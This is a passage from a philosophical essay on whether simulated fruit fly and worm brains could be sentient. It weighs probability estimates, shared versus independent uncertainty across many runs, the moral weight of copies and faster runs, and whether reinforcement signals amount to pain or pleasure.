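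Better evidence about M comes from checking what happens inside the model. Shiu and colleagues did this by testing the model against real neurons, and its success is some reason to think it captures how a fly's feeding circuit works. It is much harder to tell whether the model captures whatever makes flies sentient, if they are sentient, because nobody knows what to check.

Weir notes that the worm's nervous system is a simple mechanism only if complicated processes inside its cells make little difference. If they do make a difference, A is higher, because the living worm is more likely to be sentient than one would guess from its 302 neurons, but M is lower, because a bare simulation leaves those processes out.

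Mineault denies that virtual fly brains are conscious. In the same article he also denies that anyone has uploaded a fly, and his technical reasons mostly concern M. The connectome doesn't include the strengths of the connections, the signal delays or the electrical properties of the neurons, so modellers guess these or fit them. Many of the game-playing demonstrations also train a flexible controller on top of the connectome, which Mineault thinks makes the connectome irrelevant. Researchers are still working out how to get an intact connectome to carry a signal all the way from sensation to movement.

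The missing properties seem to me the weightiest of these reasons.

### Putting numbers in

The table gives a low and a high set of inputs for each animal. The figures for A are the ends of Duffy's ranges, except that the table uses one in 10,000 for the worm's lower end, which rounds to zero. The figures for C and M are invented, with the low set representing a sceptic and the high set a sympathiser.

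| | A | C, given A | M, given A and C | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly, low | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.000000007, or 1 in 140 million |
| Fly, high | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.045, or 1 in 22 |
| Worm, low | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.00000000001, or 1 in 100 billion |
| Worm, high | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0135, or 1 in 74 |

The low and high results differ by a factor of more than six million for the fly and more than a billion for the worm. Using the invented welfare figure from the headache example, a year of fly runs on the thousand-card cluster would equal a third of a second of one person's headache with the low inputs, and 24 days with the high inputs.

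Most of the fly's range comes from M, which contributes a factor of 10,000, compared with 50 for C and 13 for A. More research on whether living flies feel pain would therefore narrow the range only slightly.

To calculate expected welfare, someone who thinks each set of inputs equally likely to be right should average the two probabilities rather than settle on a compromise such as 1 in 50,000. The average of 1 in 22 and 1 in 140 million is about 1 in 44. Even someone who gives the high inputs only a 1% chance of being right ends up with a p of at least 0.00045, which is 64,000 times the low figure. The worm's average in Duffy's results is so far above its median for the same reason. So someone who finds the sceptic's inputs the most plausible still shouldn't hold a very low p unless they are nearly certain that the sympathiser's are wrong.

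### Zero, or nearly zero

Mineault was writing for people who had seen jokes and worries online about tormented flies, and "not conscious" is a sensible thing to tell them. In ordinary speech it means something like "you needn't worry about this", which doesn't justify setting p = 0 in the formula.

Someone who gives one run a zero probability of being sentient can never raise it, whatever the evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the starting probability by a factor that reflects how well the evidence fits, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. The probability would stay at zero even if neuroscientists discovered that a fly's pain consists of nothing more than particular neurons firing in a particular order. To justify zero, one would also need to be certain that A, C or M is false, which is hard to defend when experts are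 so divided over C and nobody is sure what M requires.

One objection to never assigning zero is that thermostats, spreadsheets and rocks would then have some probability of sentience too, so a probability above zero wouldn't set simulated flies apart. I think the best reply is to compare simulating a fly with what the hardware would otherwise be doing. A graphics card that isn't simulating a fly will often be drawing a video game. If every computation has some minute chance of being sentient, the game has it as well, and only the extra probability that comes from simulating a fly is a reason to treat the fly differently. That extra probability could be very small even for someone who never assigns zero to anything.

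Webb questions whether sentience is a yes-or-no matter, and places ants above rocks "but only just". On that view, p, the probability that the run is sentient, has no clear meaning until someone says how much sentience is enough. One could set that threshold and estimate p, or say that the run very probably has a minute degree of sentience and make w, its welfare if sentient, correspondingly small. Both approaches are coherent, but reducing both p and w because the fly is only slightly sentient counts the same reason twice.

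Whether people may ignore a probability that is above zero but below some threshold is a separate dispute, which comes up later.

### What "one in a million" means

There are no records of simulated flies turning out to be sentient on which to base a probability. An insurer who says that a house has a one in a thousand chance of burning down this year is relying on records of many similar houses. Two people also couldn't settle a bet on whether a simulated fly is sentient, because there is no agreed test. Forecasters can earn a reputation by being right about nine in ten of the things they call 90% likely, but nobody has a track record at one in a million on questions like this.

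A probability that a run is sentient is a statement of how confident someone is, and comparing it with chances we understand can make it more precise. A fair coin has about a one in a million chance of landing heads 20 times in a row, so a person who gives a run that probability should be about as surprised to learn that it was sentient as to see that many heads. Even assuming that flies are sentient and that computers can be, the sceptic sets M at one in 100,000, which corresponds to between 16 and 17 heads in a row. Setting it that low takes a lot of confidence about which features of a fly matter.

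I suspect that people often say "one in a million" because it is a familiar way to say that something won't happen. If they would have said "one in a billion" just as readily, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of at least a thousand, and so is the expected welfare. The worm's 6.8% is a warning against false precision, because it began as a rough reading of two words. Marcus Davis, who did give numbers in the post by Waldhorn and colleagues, offered them mainly to make the reasoning transparent, not as placeholders for other people's calculations. Davis also thought the ranking of the animals was probably more valuable than the numbers.

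An honest estimate of the chance that one run is sentient should not depend on how many runs are planned, because the plans are no evidence about what any one run feels. If someone puts the chance at one in a million, then lowers it to one in a trillion on hearing that a laboratory plans a billion runs, they chose the new number to keep the total small.

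## Do more runs make it likelier that anyone is there?

A billion runs may be more likely than a single run to include a sentient one, but that depends on why we are unsure whether each run is sentient.

Suppose each simulation has a one-in-a-million probability of being sentient, and someone runs a billion of them. If each simulation's chance were independent of the others, about 1,000 would be sentient, give or take a few dozen. The chance that none was sentient would be 0.999999 to the power of a billion, which is less than one in 10⁴³⁴.

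Now suppose the doubt is whether a program of this kind can feel anything at all, so the answer is the same for every run. There is a one-in-a-million chance that all billion runs are sentient, and otherwise none are. The expected number of sentient runs is again 1,000, but the actual number can only be zero or a billion.

Insurers face this difference. A company that insures a thousand houses in different cities, each with a one in a thousand chance of burning down in a given year, will usually pay for none, one or two that year. If it instead insures a thousand houses below a dam that has the same yearly chance of bursting, it will probably pay nothing for centuries and then pay for all of them at once. In either case, it can expect to pay for an average of one house a year.

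"A low probability, but a great many runs" could describe a separate chance of sentience for each run or a single uncertainty shared by all of them. If the uncertainty is shared, even a billion runs may not include a sentient one. People tend to conclude that there must be one because the phrase makes them think of lottery tickets.

### Splitting the probability

Many cases lie between these extremes, and we can describe them by splitting p into two parts:

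p = q × r

Here q is the probability that the conditions common to all the runs allow sentience. If they do, r is the probability that a given run is sentient, and the formula treats the runs as independent of one another from that point on. The chance that at least one of N runs is sentient then follows in four steps:

1. With probability 1 − q, the common conditions rule sentience out, and no run is sentient.
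2. If they allow it, each run still has a probability of 1 − r of not being sentient, so all N runs fail with probability (1 − r)^N.
3. At least one run is therefore sentient with probability 1 − (1 − r)^N, if the common conditions allow it.
4. They do so with probability q, so we multiply by q.

P(at least one) = q × (1 − (1 − r)^N)

The part in brackets is at most 1, so the result is at most q, however many runs there are. The expected number of sentient runs is N × q × r, which equals N × p however we split p into q and r.

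This is elementary probability and assumes no theory of sentience. People can reasonably disagree about q and r, but not about what follows from them. The table shows four ways to split a p of one in a million, each with a billion runs.

| q | r | Chance that at least one run is sentient | Sentient runs if the common conditions allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | practically certain | about 1,000 |
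| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | about 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | about 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 1 in a million | all billion |

In the second row, the chance of at least one sentient run reaches half its ceiling of 1 in 100 after about 6,900 runs, and 99% of it after about 46,000. The remaining runs, which are nearly all of the billion, add to the expected number of sentient runs but hardly change the chance that at least one is sentient.

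Readers can estimate their own r by supposing they knew for certain that one particular run was sentient, then asking how likely it is that the next one is too. Dividing p by r gives q. Someone who would still say "one in a million" is treating the runs as independent, like lottery tickets. Most people would probably say "almost certain" if the next run used the same program.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) works through the same problem for life on other planets. In its toy example, a galaxy has 100 billion stars, and nine unknown factors multiply together to give the chance that intelligent life arises at any one star. If each factor is exactly 0.1, the chance per star is one in a billion, the expected number of stars with intelligent life is 100, and the chance of an empty galaxy is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor can instead fall anywhere between 0 and 0.2,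 the expected number is still 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy rises to 21.45%. Every star has the same nine factors, so if several of them are low, the chance of life is low at every star.

Their example also shows that shared uncertainty can be about the size of r rather than all or nothing. In that case, more runs keep raising the chance that at least one of them is sentient, though more and more slowly.

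An expected number can therefore be a bad guide to what probably exists. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) gives an example in its forecast of how many AI systems with mind-like traits people will create. In the median case, most of these systems are consumer products such as virtual friends. But the expected total depends most on unlikely scenarios with very high numbers, where simulation participants are among the main contributors.

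### Copies, inputs and designs

Runs of a single model share nearly all their uncertainty. The questions of whether living flies are sentient, whether a computer program can be, and whether this model reproduces the right features have the same answer in every run. That makes r close to 1 and q close to p.

The answer is clearest for exact copies. A billion of them are no more likely than one to include a sentient run. Two runs with the same program, starting values, inputs and hardware go through the same steps, so it is hard to see how one could be sentient and the other not. Someone who thinks hardware matters might give different answers for a graphics card and a brain-like chip, but would still give the same answer for every copy on the same hardware.

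Varying the inputs does little to change this. A thousand sugar tests with different random spikes probably activate much the same few hundred neurons. Perhaps a network has to be very active to feel anything, in which case a simulated fly with its smell circuits stuck on might be sentient and one in the sugar test might not. Even then, there would be only a handful of kinds of run, and repeating each kind a million times would not produce a million separate chances of sentience.

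Adding different designs raises the chance of sentience more than adding runs of the same design. Every fly model shares the doubts about living flies and about computers, so on the sympathiser's figures from the previous section q is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. Suppose ten teams each built a different model, and each model had an independent 0.1 chance of getting the features right. The chance that at least one model would be sentient is 0.45 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 29%, compared with 4.5% for a single model, even if it is run a billion times.

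Ten real models would not be that independent. Many fly modellers start from the equations of Shiu and colleagues, so their models leave out the same things. If one of those things is necessary for consciousness, none of these models would be conscious.

Published work on correlated sentience is mostly about animals. Rethink Priorities' *The risks and rewards of prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* imagines a donor, Shane, who gives shrimp a 10% chance of being sentient and doesn't want to waste money on them. He could instead divide the money among shrimp, honeybees, black soldier flies, mealworms and silkworms, each with the same 10% chance. The post adds these up to a 50% chance of making a difference, and says this requires the chances to be independent. But independent chances give 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The chance would be 50% only if no two of the five could both be sentient,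 and it would be just 10% if either all five are sentient or none are.

Which figure is closest to the truth depends on how sentience evolved. Rethink Priorities suggests that the chances of sentience in different invertebrates are largely independent if it arose separately in different lineages. If sentience is hard to evolve and lineages tend to keep it, probably all invertebrates are sentient or none are. Simulated flies have a family tree too. Most of its branches are only a few years old and share their basic equations, so the all-or-none pattern seems closer to the truth for them.

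Sometimes one system's sentience implies another's. In a later example, the same post assumes that if shrimp are sentient, chickens are too. A crude fly model and a more detailed one might be related in this way if the detailed model has every relevant feature of the crude one and more. The crude model could then be sentient only if the detailed one was, so adding a billion crude runs to a single detailed run would not make it more likely that any run was sentient.

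Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, offer a more systematic way to separate shared doubts from particular ones. They assessed humans, chickens, the language models of 2024 and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA under 13 stances, which are theories or looser views about what consciousness requires. Under each stance, evidence about a system's characteristics, called indicators, raises or lowers its probability of being conscious. The model has 206 indicators, such as whether the system is carbon-based and whether it represents itself. The team averaged the results, giving more weight to stances that experts found more plausible. Doubt about which stance is right is shared across all the systems, while the indicators differ from system to system.

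The order of the steps matters when several systems are involved, because their chances of being sentient can depend on the same stance being right. Suppose one stance has a 10% chance of being right and gives each of two fly models an independent 50% chance of being sentient, while all other stances give them none. If that stance is right, there is a 25% chance that both models are sentient, so the overall chance is 2.5%. Averaging across the stances first would give each model a 5% chance, and multiplying those two figures would wrongly put the chance that both are sentient at 0.25%.

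### What an evolutionary search changes

The models in an evolutionary search have different parameter values, and some combinations might cross a threshold for sentience that others don't. Here, q is the probability that this kind of model could be sentient with the right values, and r is the chance that a given variant has them.

The million runs in the earlier worm search example come from only 100,000 models, because each model has ten trials with the same values. If r is one in 10,000 and the models are independent, at least one almost certainly has the right values, so the chance that at least one run is sentient is almost q. If all million runs were identical, that chance would be q × r, which is 10,000 times smaller, although p and the expected number of sentient runs would be the same.

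But the models in a search aren't independent, because each new one is a slightly altered copy of one or two earlier models. If the 100,000 models amount to only 1,000 distinct combinations of values, the chance that any of them is right falls to about 10% of q. Repeating the whole search from 100 different random populations would raise it back to nearly q.

Nobody seems to have published an analysis of sentience in searches of this kind. These figures too are only elementary probability with invented inputs.

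A long search can also raise r, and p with it, if sentience helps a model score well. Suppose one model in a population of 100 is sentient, its descendants inherit sentience, and their advantage makes the ratio of sentient to non-sentient models grow by 10% each generation. Unless the line dies out by chance while it is still rare, half the population will be sentient after about 48 generations and 99% after about 96. In a search of 1,000 generations, the great majority of runs would then be sentient. An estimate of expected welfare for such a search should use the average of p over all generations, because the first generation's figure could be far too low.

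This probably doesn't happen in the searches people run now. They reward simple behaviour, such as steering towards salt, which a small circuit can manage, and there is no particular reason to think sentience would help. Selection leaves r the same on average if sentience makes no difference to the score, and removes sentience if it makes a model slower to respond.

A search also can't change q. It can adjust the strength of a synapse, but it can't evolve hormones or slow chemical messages if the equations have no terms for them, and it can't make computers capable of experience if they aren't. Natural evolution could add new cells, chemicals and whole organs, and it has produced sentient animals at least once. Simulating evolution with the same freedom would be much more likely to raise p than tuning a fixed worm circuit, but a simulation on the scale of natural evolution is far beyond any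 existing computer.

### Living insects share their uncertainty too

A billion living insects, like a billion runs of a simulation, are not a billion separate chances of sentience. When Duffy gives fruit flies a 45% probability of being sentient, the doubt is about fruit flies in general. The figure doesn't mean that 45% of them are sentient and the rest, with the same kind of brain, feel nothing. A room with a million healthy adult flies is therefore about as likely to contain a sentient fly as a room with one. Rethink Priorities explicitly assumes, for its calculations, that all members of a species are sentient to the same degree.

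Individual flies have different genes and injuries, and a larva's brain is very different from an adult's. So r may be a little below 1 for adults, and larvae may need a separate estimate. But the main difference between living and simulated flies is that living flies have a higher q, because their q doesn't depend on computers being capable of experience or on a modeller having copied the right features. Anyone who dismisses the simulations because the uncertainty about them is shared would also have to dismiss farmed insects.

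The doubts about living and simulated flies also overlap. The formula for p in the previous section assumed that a simulated fly can be sentient only if living flies are. On that assumption, simulations don't raise the chance that some fly, living or simulated, is sentient. They only raise the number of sentient flies there would be if the shared doubts were resolved in favor of sentience.

### Which decision rules notice the difference

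The expected amount of suffering is the same whether the runs' chances of being sentient are independent or shared. If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of being sentient, and would contain one unit of suffering if it were, preventing a billion runs prevents 1,000 expected units. Someone who simply maximises expected value therefore can't answer the argument from numbers by pointing out that the uncertainty is shared.

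Under rules that allow for risk aversion, it matters whether the runs' chances of sentience are independent or shared. Moving from independent to wholly shared chances nearly eliminates the concern under one rule and almost doubles it under another. Rethink Priorities describes people who dislike the prospect of their efforts achieving nothing, and models this by squaring the probability of doing at least a given amount of good. Under that rule, preventing the billion runs is worth about 982 units if the chances are independent and 0.001 if they are wholly shared. For people who mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes, the post squares the probability of doing better than each bad outcome. The runs then count as about 1,018 units of suffering if the chances are independent and 2,000 if they are shared. Zuradzki, in a commentary on Jonathan Birch's proposals for taking precautions when sentience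 is uncertain, asks for a clearer distinction between forms of risk aversion because they lead to different policies.

Some philosophers would treat extremely small probabilities as zero, a proposal Zhao mentions in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*. Anyone who adopts this rule has to say which probability it applies to. If it applies to the chance that a given run is sentient, one in a million may be small enough to ignore, whether the uncertainty is shared across runs or the chances are independent. If it applies to the chance that at least one run is sentient, they can ignore the runs when the uncertainty is shared but not when the chances are independent.

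Shared uncertainty also weakens a familiar argument for maximising expected value, which is that good and bad luck even out over many decisions. In one of Zhao's examples, a disease has infected 1,000 people. A risky response has a 50% chance of saving them all, and a safe one is certain to save 400. If 100 such cases arise independently, there is only about a 2.8% chance that taking the risk every time saves no more people than always playing it safe. If a single coin toss decided all 100 cases, that chance would be 50%, the same as for one case.

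Decisions about fly simulations are more like the single coin toss. A reader commenting on Wilkinson's *Can an evidentialist be risk averse*, a paper on risk in moral decisions, made a similar point about long-run arguments in general. The reader's examples of uncertainty shared by many decisions included doubt about what consciousness requires. The reader suggested assuming each possible answer to the shared question in turn and averaging only under that assumption, as the formula with q and r does.

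Zhao's own version of the argument covers all the uncertain decisions that a person makes in a lifetime, or that people make collectively, so it doesn't require the same decision to recur. Most of those decisions have nothing to do with simulated flies. Luck may still even out over a series that long and varied, but a thousand separate decisions about the same fly model would count as little more than one.

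## How much would each run add, and do repeats count?

Even someone sure that simulated flies are sentient would need to know w, the welfare of a run per minute of simulated time. They would also need to know whether two runs in the same state contain twice the welfare of one, as the argument assumes.

### Exact repeats

Suppose two brains are identical down to the last atom and both are in pain. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) uses "Duplication" for the view that there are two pains, which feel alike, and "Unification" for the view that there is only one pain, produced by both brains.

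Bostrom defends Duplication mainly by showing what would follow if Unification were true. Copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain. Torturing someone would be less wrong, or not wrong at all, if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere. If the universe is infinite, which Bostrom thinks quite likely, chance would produce every possible human brain state, so nobody could cause a new pain.

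Unification also makes it hard to explain how observations can be evidence. If the temperature of the cosmic background radiation is 2.7 kelvin, far more observers in an infinite universe will measure 2.7 than will measure 3.1 by mistake, which is why a reading of 2.7 is evidence for that temperature. Under Unification, each distinct experience counts only once, however many observers have it, so mistaken readings would be as common as correct ones.

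The philosopher Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification Bostrom could find. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps them piece by piece until all their matter has changed places. You never seem to move across the table, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about who you are, and that there can be two streams of experience throughout, whichever one is yours.

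Bostrom's case is strong, although a defender of Unification could still look for another explanation of why hurting people is wrong in an infinite universe. But Duplication only establishes that there are two experiences, and someone could accept that and still value the second one less. This is easier to believe about pleasures, where people often care about variety, than about pains. If two people have identical headaches, the second isn't milder because of the first.

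In one of the browser games from September, the player uses the keyboard to fire a simulated fly's command neurons and steer the fly towards a target, and the winner gets a link to share. Anyone who opens the link sees the same race, because their computer simulates the same brain again with the same key presses. If 1,000 people replay a 30-second race, Duplication implies that they add more than eight hours of fly time, while Unification implies that they add nothing, since every moment of the race has already happened once.

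A video of the race, like *FlyJack*'s saved recordings, would add nothing on either view. *Consciousness of simulations and uploads*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a harder case in between, where someone logs everything each neuron in a brain does, then builds a second brain whose neurons ignore their inputs and follow the log. Its neurons would go through the same states as the original's, but none would respond to any other. Someone who thinks experience depends on how neurons affect one another should count the replay link but not the brain that follows the log.

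### Batches and half-copies

Runs in a batch share one stored copy of the wiring, which might seem to make them less than fully separate. Bostrom offers a way to check, using a computer that runs a conscious program on copper wires:

1. Signals pass along a wire.
2. Someone imagines a plane that divides the wire lengthwise, with no current crossing it.
3. Someone inserts a thin sheet of insulation along the plane.
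4. Someone cuts through the insulation and moves the two halves far apart.

Once every other component has been treated the same way, two computers are running the program. If Duplication is true, there must also be two experiences, and the second must have begun at step 3, because imagining a plane changes nothing and step 4 only separates halves that already work independently. Before step 3, current would have flowed around a blockage in one half by passing through the other. Afterwards, each half would respond to its own inputs whatever happened in the other.

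The runs in a batch pass this test. If a programmer changes the input to one fly, its voltages change but those of the other 31 flies do not. All the runs read the same wiring, but none of them alters it, so sharing it doesn't let one run affect another.

Runs in a batch usually get different inputs, so they could count separately even under Unification. But under that view, runs count separately only if their experiences differ, and different voltages might not feel different. A million sugar tests with different random spikes might all produce the same taste of sugar, which would count as one experience under Unification.

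Bostrom also considers computers that are only partly doubled. If an engineer doubles each small component and merges the outputs immediately, there is still only one experience, because a single component is too simple to produce an experience by itself. Once the doubled stretches of computation are long enough to do so, that part of the experience exists twice. So a computer that performs every calculation twice to catch errors, and compares the results at each step, is probably simulating one fly, whereas two computers that each simulate a whole minute before comparing results are simulating two.

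The oddest cases involve insulation that leaks at random, or a computer with unreliable parts that happens to make no errors. Bostrom argues that because reliability is a matter of degree, the amount of experience must be too, so a machine might contain 0.85 or 1.78 of an experience. On his view, a fraction of a pain would feel exactly like a whole one, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do.

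This offers a reply to Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips. As the neurons are replaced, the quantity of experience could fall while its quality stayed the same, so the patient would notice no change. It makes little difference to counting simulated flies, because ordinary processors are so reliable that each run should count as almost exactly one. The random inputs in many fly experiments don't change this, because the computer still runs the program reliably.

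### Fast and slow runs

T counts simulated time, so a fly that runs at ten times real speed adds ten hours to T for every hour on the clock. It is controversial whether the fly also has ten times as much experience. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) think digital minds could gain enormously from mass production, and their case relies partly on the intuition that faster minds fit more experience into an hour. Mogensen argues in *Welfare and Felt Duration* that this intuition is mistaken.

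In one thought experiment, tiny probes record everything in a woman's nervous system from birth to death, and engineers then simulate her whole life at different speeds. One simulation takes less than an hour and another takes decades. Both go through the same states in the same order, and she could never tell which one she was in. It seems intuitive that both lives contain the same amount of pleasure and pain.

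Mogensen objects that two experiences aren't equally bad just because they can't be told apart. Suppose one mind with almost no memory feels a constant pain for one second, and another feels the same pain for two. Every moment of the longer pain feels exactly like a moment of the shorter one, yet the longer pain seems twice as bad.

One could argue instead that the same computation must always produce the same welfare. Mogensen replies that abstract models of computation leave out how long each step takes, a known weakness of using them to describe minds. A commenter on *Welfare and felt duration*, a forum post about the paper, thinks the argument can still work without any theory of computation, and imagines two identical brains that go through the same physical events, one twice as fast as the other.

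Ordinary feelings that time has sped up don't settle the matter. A passage in the forum thread *Sentience and clock speed* points out that a drug can make thoughts race without much changing how fast the brain performs its basic computations. A faster chip, by contrast, speeds up everything in the model by the same factor.

If Mogensen is right, faster hardware reduces the welfare at stake in a given experiment. The sugar test takes about 81 times as long on an ordinary computer as on the twelve Intel chips, so the slower run would contain about 81 times as much experience. The thousand-card cluster would produce 1,000 years of experience in a year instead of 1,460, but the difference could be much larger for worms. A graphics card that simulates 5,000 worms side by side at real speed would produce 5,000 years of experience in a year on either view, but if it simulates one worm at 5,000 times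 real speed, it would produce only one year on Mogensen's view.

There is some reason to measure pain in simulated time rather than real time, at least when a run is slow because the processor keeps stopping to do other work. Few people would count an hour's pause in the middle of a painful run as an hour of pain, and a slow run may be little more than a series of tiny pauses.

Mogensen accepts a version of this point. Some psychologists think consciousness comes in separate moments, perhaps with gaps between them. If each moment of pain lasts x milliseconds and each gap y milliseconds, filling the gaps with more moments multiplies the pain in an hour by at most 1 + y/x. With moments of 10 milliseconds and gaps of 30, the pain could at most quadruple. A mind that ran a million times faster than ours could have a million times as much pain per hour only if we are conscious for about a millionth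 of our waking lives.

### Very short runs, pauses and deletion

*FPGAFly* showed its network each image for only a tenth of a second. If an experience takes longer than that to form, and the network resets before each image, those runs contain no experience.

In people, a tenth of a second may well be too short. Mogensen describes an experiment by Michael Herzog and colleagues in which volunteers watched a stream of vertical lines. When two opposite shifts in the lines came within 450 milliseconds of each other, they cancelled out, and neither affected what people saw. With three shifts, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the last two were closer together. This suggests that the brain collects visual information in windows of about 450 milliseconds and updates what we see only at the end of each window.

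Flies are quicker. A flickering light looks steady to a person at about 60 flashes a second, but Mogensen gives a range of 200 to 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. An assassin fly takes 6 to 9 milliseconds to process an image and prepare an action, and its whole hunt lasts about a quarter of a second. In the standard fly model, spikes take 1.8 milliseconds to reach the next neuron, so a signal could pass through at most about 55 neurons in a row in a tenth of a second. A lot can happen in that time, but nobody knows how much has to happen before a fly feels something.

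Pausing a run seems harmless. The program stores every voltage and later continues from the same values, so the pause doesn't affect anything that happens in the simulation.

Deleting a run could be a harm if it cuts off experiences that would have been good. The loss would be the same size as the loss from not starting another equally good run, because in both cases the simulated time never happens. If the experiences would have been bad, deletion prevents harm. Death also frustrates people's plans and their wish to go on living. The usual fly model has no plans and keeps no memories, so it is hard to see what deletion would frustrate.

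Forgetting pain doesn't make it harmless, though. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, mentions a survey of German doctors who used the sedative midazolam during endoscopies. Patients moaned and sometimes screamed, and most remembered nothing afterwards. Resetting a simulated fly would likewise erase the record of any pain, but the pain would still have happened.

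### How much could a fly feel?

The headache example gives a sentient simulated fly a w of −0.001, a thousandth of the person's −1. One reason to go lower is that flies have far fewer neurons. According to Gizmodo, a human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. That is about half a million times as many as the male fly's network and 285 million times as many as the worm. If pain's intensity were proportional to neuron count, the fly's w would be about −0.000002, 500 times smaller than the example assumes.

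We have no good reason to expect how bad a pain is to be proportional to the number of neurons in the brain. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, and few of us think their pains are three times as bad.

A better reason is that much of human suffering depends on abilities that a fly may lack. Mogensen notes that pain gets better or worse depending on how much we attend to it, what we expect to happen next, and whether we tend to imagine the worst. A person with a headache may also worry about missing work. A fly probably has no such worries, and the standard model of a fly doesn't simulate expectations at all. But if a fly can't worry about its pain, it also can't take comfort in knowing that the pain will end.

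In 2023, Rethink Priorities compared how far apart the best and worst feelings of different animals might be. For the black soldier fly, a farmed insect, its middle estimate was 1.3% of the human range, with a 90% interval from zero to about 20%. These figures already account for the chance that the insect feels nothing, so multiplying them by a probability of sentience would count that doubt twice.

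If 1.3% were the right figure for a simulated fly that is sentient, w would be −0.013. A year on the thousand-card cluster would then come to about 100 minutes of headache instead of eight. At the top of the range, it would be about 25 hours. But these estimates are for a living insect. Some of the simulation's omissions might weaken its feelings without eliminating them, which would be a reason to move w closer to zero.

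Tomasik makes a similar comparison between flies and much simpler programs that use reinforcement learning. Such a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts itself to get more reward in future. Tomasik guesses that, per adjustment, a fruit fly matters thousands of times more than one of these programs, though he says he made the number up. A computer can make thousands of adjustments in the time a fly makes one, so he suggests that the learning programs on a graduate student's laptop might matter about as much as one insect.

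### Would the experience be good or bad?

Tomasik thinks sentience comes in degrees, and that learning from reward resembles part of what makes an animal's life go well or badly. He concludes that today's programs deserve a very small amount of moral consideration. He adds that someone who thinks sentience is all or nothing should still give them some chance of being sentient. But even if he is right, it is hard to tell whether such a program would be enjoying itself.

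Tomasik shows why we can't infer whether a reward feels good or bad from its sign. Suppose a program gets a reward of 0 for each step that it keeps a pole balanced and −1 when the pole falls. Adding a constant c to every reward changes the total over a fixed number of steps N from Σr to Σr + Nc. The extra Nc is the same whatever the program does, so the best actions stay the same. If c is 2, every reward is positive but the program's behaviour hasn't changed, so it would be strange if its misery had turned into happiness.

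The sizes of rewards are no more reliable. In one shooting game that Tomasik cites, the designers shaped the behaviour of computer-controlled enemies by giving them a reward of −1 for being killed and −0.000002 for being wounded. If these numbers measured pain, being killed would hurt as much as half a million wounds.

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a measure that doesn't depend on the reward alone. They identify a program's happiness with its prediction error, which is how much better things have turned out than it expected:

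δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward, V(s) is the value the program expected from its previous situation, V(s′) is the value it expects from its new one, and γ is a discount on future rewards. Suppose a program expects −5, receives a punishment of −1, and now expects 0. Its prediction error is −1 + 0 + 5 = 4, so by this measure it is happy when it is punished.

That fits the feeling of relief, but it doesn't easily explain pain that we expect. *Do reinforcement learning systems feel pain or pleasure? (2016)*, a blog post responding to Tomasik, argues that pleasure and pain don't depend strongly on expectations. A burn that you fully expect still hurts, although the prediction error may be zero. Tomasik himself distinguishes liking something from learning about it. In trained animals, dopamine neurons respond to a signal that a reward is coming, but most of the pleasure comes later,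 from the reward itself.

Other critics doubt that the reward reaches the program at all. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, considers a simple network that processes an input, produces an action, and only then has its connections adjusted according to the reward. The reward doesn't affect how the network processes that input, so the network can't be evaluating the input as good or bad. *A mesa-optimization perspective on AI valence* makes a related objection to Tomasik, and adds that only a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal could feel good or bad. Its author now regards such a search as one requirement among others.

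Butlin sees no reason to think that a system must be learning in order to feel, and Tomasik points out that a person who lost the ability to learn from reward would still have experiences. So the fixed connections of the standard fly model don't rule out feeling.

### Punishing a simulated fly

In Wormuth's Doom demonstration, unlike in Butlin's simple network, the punishment enters the simulated brain, through two dopamine neurons called PPL101. Wormuth describes the signal as "reinforcement". In living flies, these neurons belong to a group through which the fly learns to avoid things that came with an electric shock, while it learns to approach things that came with sugar through another group of dopamine neurons. This is a stronger reason to call the signal negative than a minus sign in a program.

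But in a living fly, the dopamine changes how strongly other neurons affect one another, and the standard model doesn't include this. Unless the programmer adds a rule for it, stimulating the two cells makes them fire and pass on small changes in voltage, like any other neurons. A programmer could just as easily make damage activate the sugar-sensing neurons and label the signal "pain", and the simulated fly would probably respond by extending its proboscis, as it would to sugar.

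Butlin proposes conditions for a state to be a good or bad feeling, which can be checked instead of relying on the state's label. The state has to pick out something, such as a stimulus or an action, and motivate the system to seek or avoid it. He tentatively adds that it should do this by feeding into further processing rather than by triggering movement directly. A network that pulls away from heat by reflex might fail that last condition, while one that weighs the heat against nearby food would have a better claim to meeting it.

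The same goes for games that let users strike or burn a virtual fly. If doing so only changes the picture on the screen, it can't hurt the simulated brain. If it activates the neurons that detect heat or injury in a living fly, whether it hurts depends on what the rest of the network does with the signal. Tomasik warns that sympathy is a poor guide here, because people respond to bodies and faces. They pity a fly on fire more easily than a batch of runs on a computing cluster, even if the same thing is happening inside both.

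### Does evolutionary search make things worse?

An evolutionary search discards nearly all of its models, but this differs from early death in the wild. Some writers whom Tomasik cites believe that suffering outweighs happiness among wild animals, often because most young animals die soon after birth. Those animals die of hunger, disease and predators, which can hurt. A worm model is discarded because of a low score it receives after its trial has ended. The score never enters the network, so Butlin's point about rewards applies even more clearly.

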